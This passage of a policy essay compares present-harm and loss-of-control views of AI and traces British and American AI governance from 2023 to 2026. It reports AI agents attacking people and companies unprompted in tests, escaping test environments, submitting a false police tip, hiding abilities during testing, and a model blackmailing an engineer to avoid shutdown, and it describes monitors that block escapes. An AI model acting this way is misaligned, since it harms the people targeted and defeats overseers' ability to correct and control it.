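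| Reward-seeking in o3 | Laboratory, without safety training | None |
| Dialect and CV experiments | Laboratory | None directly |
| Workday | Ordinary use | Rejections that applicants attribute to discrimination |
| Companion chatbots | Ordinary use | Deaths that families attribute partly to the products |

So far, ordinary use of AI has plausibly hurt far more people than AI acting outside its operators' control, especially if we include older systems such as the Dutch benefits model. The advice to deal with present uses was good. The table doesn't support the other half of the political claim. Agents have attacked real people and companies without being told to, and the model that did this most was among the most capable of its time.

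The autonomy results and the CV experiments both came from tests, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss only the autonomy results for that reason. If anything, some of the autonomy tests were more realistic, since they involved real companies and a real maintainer. It would also be inconsistent to treat one attempted attack as proof of a coming catastrophe but wait for a final judgment against Workday before worrying about bias.

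The 2026 incidents look quite like the early warning Brooks expected. It is harder to say whether the warning leaves enough time to respond, partly because people disagree about what the incidents mean. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", while others attributed it to a badly configured test.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best recent case for concentrating on deployment in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will arrive as fast as organisations change. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

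Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing between inventing a method and using it. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Hospitals are also slow to rely on AI, and have reason to be. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions came after the doctor had noticed the problem.

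Narayanan and Kapoor then distinguish ability from power, arguing that a system can do damage only through the access people give it. They expect companies to demand proof of reliability in minor tasks before handing over important ones. Engineers can also limit a system's permissions, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers never wanted, as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

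Finally, they argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a persuasive email can read the same whether it is meant for marketing or fraud. They therefore favour putting defences where the attack would land, such as in email filters. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose confining powerful models to a few approved companies because they think this would fail and concentrate power.

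The incidents of 2026 support much of this. A maintainer's ordinary caution stopped the worst attack in AISI's exercise. The technical safeguards were also normal engineering. AISI responded by tightening its network controls and using monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar tool, which stops a model that tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, and then alerts a person.

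But people did not extend access as cautiously as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Anthropic's models got access because someone had misconfigured a test. AISI also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might write malicious code that a maintainer doesn't recognise.

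Use-based rules that apply only at deployment would also have missed these incidents, because Anthropic and AISI were testing models in configurations that no customer could buy. Narayanan and Kapoor could fix this without abandoning their view by counting a developer's own tests and internal work as deployment. A regulator would then need access to the developer before the developer had sold anything, which is close to what supporters of model-based regulation want.

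AlgorithmWatch, which published the account of lobbying over the EU's ethics guidelines, argued in a 2025 position paper that policy should still centre on deployment and on who holds power now. Its concern with power also applies to autonomy incidents, because the companies that build these models largely decide whether to look for unintended actions, how to judge their severity and when to tell people. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip more than eleven weeks after Claude had submitted it. Campaigners who want outsiders to be able to check on powerful companies have good reason to ask for reports on such incidents, whatever they think about superintelligence.

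### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many of those who want to focus on present harms also say that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions. Jordan and Crawford had used the word "distract" about superintelligence years earlier, and the argument became much more common in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction.

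Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants from the United States and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about different risks. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

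The catastrophic headlines increased readers' concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which stayed high. The distraction claim therefore did not hold for these readers. In every group, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about policy. Participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas people who repeat the claim often have years of news coverage in mind. Survey respondents can also rate every risk as serious, but a parliament has limited time, and a research funder can't spend the same million pounds on two subjects.

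The experiments also didn't include legislators and officials, the people critics most often accuse of being distracted. Schiff's documents can't fill that gap, because they date from before 2021, when almost nobody in government was talking about extinction. Testing the political version of the claim would require comparing what legislators and funders did before and after the warnings of 2023, including which subjects they dropped.

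## What did governments outside the EU change after 2022?

The changes are easiest to follow in Britain and the United States. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, both governments had started work on the risk of losing control of AI, and by mid-2025 both had dropped bias from their AI institutes' agendas. Officials' beliefs about machine learning help explain the first change but have little to do with the second.

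### Britain's turn to safety

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, much as the Lords committee had recommended in 2018. It also announced a taskforce, mainly to build up Britain's own abilities in large models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes the changes that followed. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. In July the government disbanded its AI Council, which had promoted the use of AI in business. By September the taskforce had been renamed and was evaluating the risks of the most advanced models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

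The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists bias mitigation among the issues to address, along with fairness and privacy. It covers the most capable models at more length, which the signatories thought could cause harm through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase is in the introductory text of the EU AI Act, which negotiators agreed the following month.

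The declaration gives a reason for concern that "just statistics" had obscured, which is that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

The institute's original remit covered both bias and autonomy risk. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans to test models for abilities that help criminals, harms to society such as biased outputs and discrimination, weak safeguards, and signs that a model might escape control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise", which suggests the government was not confident that progress would be slow.

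### The committee that thought safety had gone too far

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported three months after the summit. It thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and might leave Britain dependent on foreign technology companies. It called fears of a threat to human existence exaggerated, judging that such a threat was almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

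This resembles the view of the 2018 Lords committee. Michael Wooldridge, whose evidence had persuaded that committee that there had been "little to no progress" on general AI, was the specialist adviser to the 2024 inquiry. But the 2024 committee heard more disagreement. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell said they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they still lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, and he couldn't say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to add it.

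The committee kept the descriptive claim but dropped most of the predictive one. It wrote that language models are designed around probability and plausibility, not factual accuracy, but that they can do "a surprisingly wide range of economically useful tasks" and might improve dramatically within three years. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models because it thought relying on companies' voluntary promises would be naive.

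The committee's confidence that the danger is more than a decade away is harder to defend. The government's chief scientific adviser had told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs even for lesser catastrophes, such as one that kills a thousand people. The committee called this a blind spot that needed urgent attention, but it should also have been less sure of its forecast because it didn't know what signs to look for.

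The spending figures in the report appear to support the complaint about balance. The government had allocated £100 million to the institute over two years and £400,000 to a competition for making AI fairer. But regulators also enforced equality and data protection law from their own budgets, so the two figures don't cover all British spending on bias and safety. The government rejected the criticism, and a spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI* (2024) said that "the future of AI is safe AI".

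### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that its work wouldn't change, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan to test for biased outputs. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said he was "deeply concerned".

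The announcement's examples were all of misuse, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, but the institute's remit still included autonomy risk. Ten days later, the government told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. A House of Lords Library briefing describes two teams at the institute that work on these risks. One designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and the other funds research on making systems follow human intentions.

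The announcement cited nothing about how machine learning works as a reason for dropping bias. The timing suggests a political reason. Three days before Kyle's announcement was due, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that governments were too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle struck "a very similar note". The pairing of bias with freedom of speech also matches a common complaint among American conservatives that work on bias is a form of censorship. This evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle may simply have wanted the institute to do what no other British regulator could.

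### The House of Lords changes its tone

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control". He said he wasn't forecasting a Hollywood film, and that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it. His warning is compatible with the view that machines have no intentions.

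The House of Lords debated his warning on 8 January 2026. Parallel Parliament (2026) records thirteen speakers, and most sounded very different from the committee that had called AI's risks "far more mundane" in 2018. Lord Fairfax, who had asked for the debate, wanted Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international ban.

Two of the speakers had served on the earlier committees. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 inquiry that opposed blanket regulation of AI, now wanted "binding legislation with clear mandates" before general AI or superintelligence arrived. Baroness Harding, who had been a member of the 2024 committee that thought existential fears were exaggerated, now spoke of "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control. She suggested an inquiry like the one in the 1980s that led to Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. Their speeches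 are better evidence of a change of mind than two documents with different authors, though peers who are worried about a subject are more likely to join a debate on it.

Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was also sceptical. She said there was a lot of hype about general AI, and that a growing number of experts thought language models would never achieve it without a physical body. Their view is close to Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning. She worried more about fragile infrastructure. A blackout in Berlin had just cut off 45,000 households, and an AI system that predicts floods is useless without electricity. She also warned against treating a computer's judgement as infallible.

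Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, took the risk seriously but explained it differently. "AI will not evade human control because it suddenly becomes clever", she said. It would do so because people had built systems in which nobody was responsible, could see what was happening or could step in quickly enough. This applies the social critics' argument about responsibility to autonomy risk instead of bias. She therefore supported giving the AI Security Institute more power.

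The minister, Lord Leong, accepted that some experts expected general AI by 2030. But he said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". He was the only speaker to mention discrimination, and he relied on equality and data protection law to prevent it. Clement-Jones asked whether this approach let the developers of general models avoid regulation, and Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Two weeks later, another peer asked when Parliament would see a law on superintelligence, and Leong restated a "context-based approach", as Parallel Parliament (2026) also records. The government now talked about general AI very differently from the 2018 committee, but its rules still depended on how AI was used.

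In the autumn, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then argued that Britain had in effect banned it already, because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted a lawyer who said this was an overstatement. A developer that copies protected work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't forbid building the model.

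In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and took credit for banning AI tools that create intimate images of women without their consent. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider covering loss of control in its planned cybersecurity law and would prepare for emergencies involving AI agents.

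These were mostly plans. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models. The AI Security Institute could test a model before release only if the developer agreed, and no law required companies to report serious incidents. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wanted a G20 agreement in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) in The Straits Times. On the same occasion, the institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations".

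### An American order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to report how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. GPT-4 would have been well below the general threshold, so the rule mostly applied to models that nobody had yet released.

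The White House's 2016 argument could not justify this kind of rule. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". It also directed agencies to tackle discrimination in hiring, housing, benefits and criminal justice. In March 2024 the White House budget office followed up by telling agencies to check AI that affected people's rights for discrimination, and to stop using it if they couldn't meet the requirements.

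Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Acting by executive order was quick, but it meant the next president could revoke the order without Congress. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Trump's replacement order called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". "Bias" here means political slant, not disadvantage to a group. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects, the rules that the four-fifths benchmark supports. In July he ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Wired reported that researchers working with the American AI Safety Institute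 had received new instructions to reduce ideological bias, which left out "AI fairness" and "AI safety".

The federal government stayed interested in AI safety but narrowed its focus. In June 2025 the administration renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The AI Action Plan, published the next month, recommended removing references to diversity and misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. It also proposed research into how models work and how to control them, because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. Federal agencies still had to test and monitor their own high-impact AI.

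The administration objected to civil rights policies it considered unfair, whether the unequal results came from a neural network or a paper test, so none of these changes depended on a new theory of machine learning.

### State laws for the largest developers

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to take care that their models didn't cause a catastrophe and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. This is the standard argument for use-based regulation.

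A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies regardless of how people use a model. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

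Under SB 53, a start-up with revenue of $400 million that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but doesn't have to publish a safety framework. A hospital that builds a small model to decide who gets treatment has no duties under the law, however much harm a mistake could do.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
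|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order, 2023 | A training run above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Report training, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
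| New York, RAISE Act | A developer of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A large developer of the most advanced models | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The Illinois audit addresses a weakness in the other laws, which largely leave companies to check their own compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois is the first state to require such an audit. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, so the main effect of these laws may come from publicity.

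California's law explicitly covers autonomy risk. It treats a model evading its developer's control as a possible catastrophe if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But developers must report a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and deception only if the model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke it. The law would probably not have required a report of Mythos 5's attack on a software project during the British exercise.

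The state laws don't cover ordinary bias. A model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants wouldn't meet California's definition of a catastrophe. California addresses that problem through separate civil rights rules on employers' use of automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that obstruct national policy. He singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, on the grounds that it might force models to give false results.

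### Bias and loss of control under one heading

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote with about a hundred other experts. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, grouped unreliable answers, bias and loss of control as "malfunctions", because in each case a system causes harm that nobody intended. Both imaginary hiring models fit this heading. One learned to prefer group A and the other to withdraw vacancies, in both cases because the employer had asked for something slightly different from what it wanted.

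The experts had measurements of bias in existing products, but they agreed that existing systems couldn't yet undermine human control. The House of Lords Library summarises two ways they thought people could lose that control. People might stop supervising a system properly, because its decisions are too fast or complex or because competitors have automated more. Or the system might actively work against its supervisors, for instance by hiding its abilities during a test. The first doesn't require advanced abilities, and even someone who thinks AI is "just statistics" should find it plausible, since people already trust simple scoring tools too much.

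The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, kept a section on loss of control but dropped the one on bias. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the report to emerging risks from the most advanced models. This was a reasonable way to avoid repeating other work, but officials who relied on the new edition would no longer find both subjects covered together.

### What changed officials' minds?

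Better models alone can't explain the timing. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks in 2020, and few governments reacted. ChatGPT made a difference partly because ministers could try it themselves. Yet after four months of public excitement about it, the British government had produced a taskforce to build models and a white paper that proposed regulating AI according to how it was used.

The turn to safety came in the ten weeks after that. GPT-4 had appeared in mid-March. Later that month, thousands of people, including Bengio and Russell, signed a letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and six days later all three signed the statement on extinction. He announced the summit on 7 June. Given this timing, the warnings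 were most likely the immediate cause, though they would have had much less influence if the models had been unimpressive.

The Lords debate of 2026 fits this explanation. Speakers repeatedly quoted Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of AI companies, and said little about experiments. One exception was Lord Goldsmith, who mentioned a test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Deferring to experts is sensible for people who can't check the research themselves, but officials had also deferred to experts in 2016, when most of those they consulted thought general AI was decades away.

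Lobbying influenced who spoke and what they asked for. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie thanked it for briefings. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the House of Lords Library counted over 100 parliamentarians among its supporters. The government still refused the ban.

The companies' influence is harder to judge. The Open Data Institute told the 2024 Lords committee that big technology firms had largely shaped the summit's view of risk. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, feared that companies would use talk of an apocalypse to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. The companies' influence may help explain why Britain chose voluntary testing, but it doesn't fit the American state laws, whose heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. Many companies and investors had also opposed SB 1047.

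*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) offers the broader explanation that competing stories about the future limit which policies seem possible. It compares one text each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress, and critics of present harms. This comparison can show how each story supports a different policy, but with so few texts and no interviews with officials, it can't show which story persuaded anyone.

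By autumn 2026, the actions of AI systems had more influence on Britain's debate over AI legislation than they had in 2023. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited agents that had broken out of tests and entered government systems as a reason to legislate. Breese also attributes the change to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Britain also had a new prime minister, which may partly explain why the government had become willing to consider legislation.
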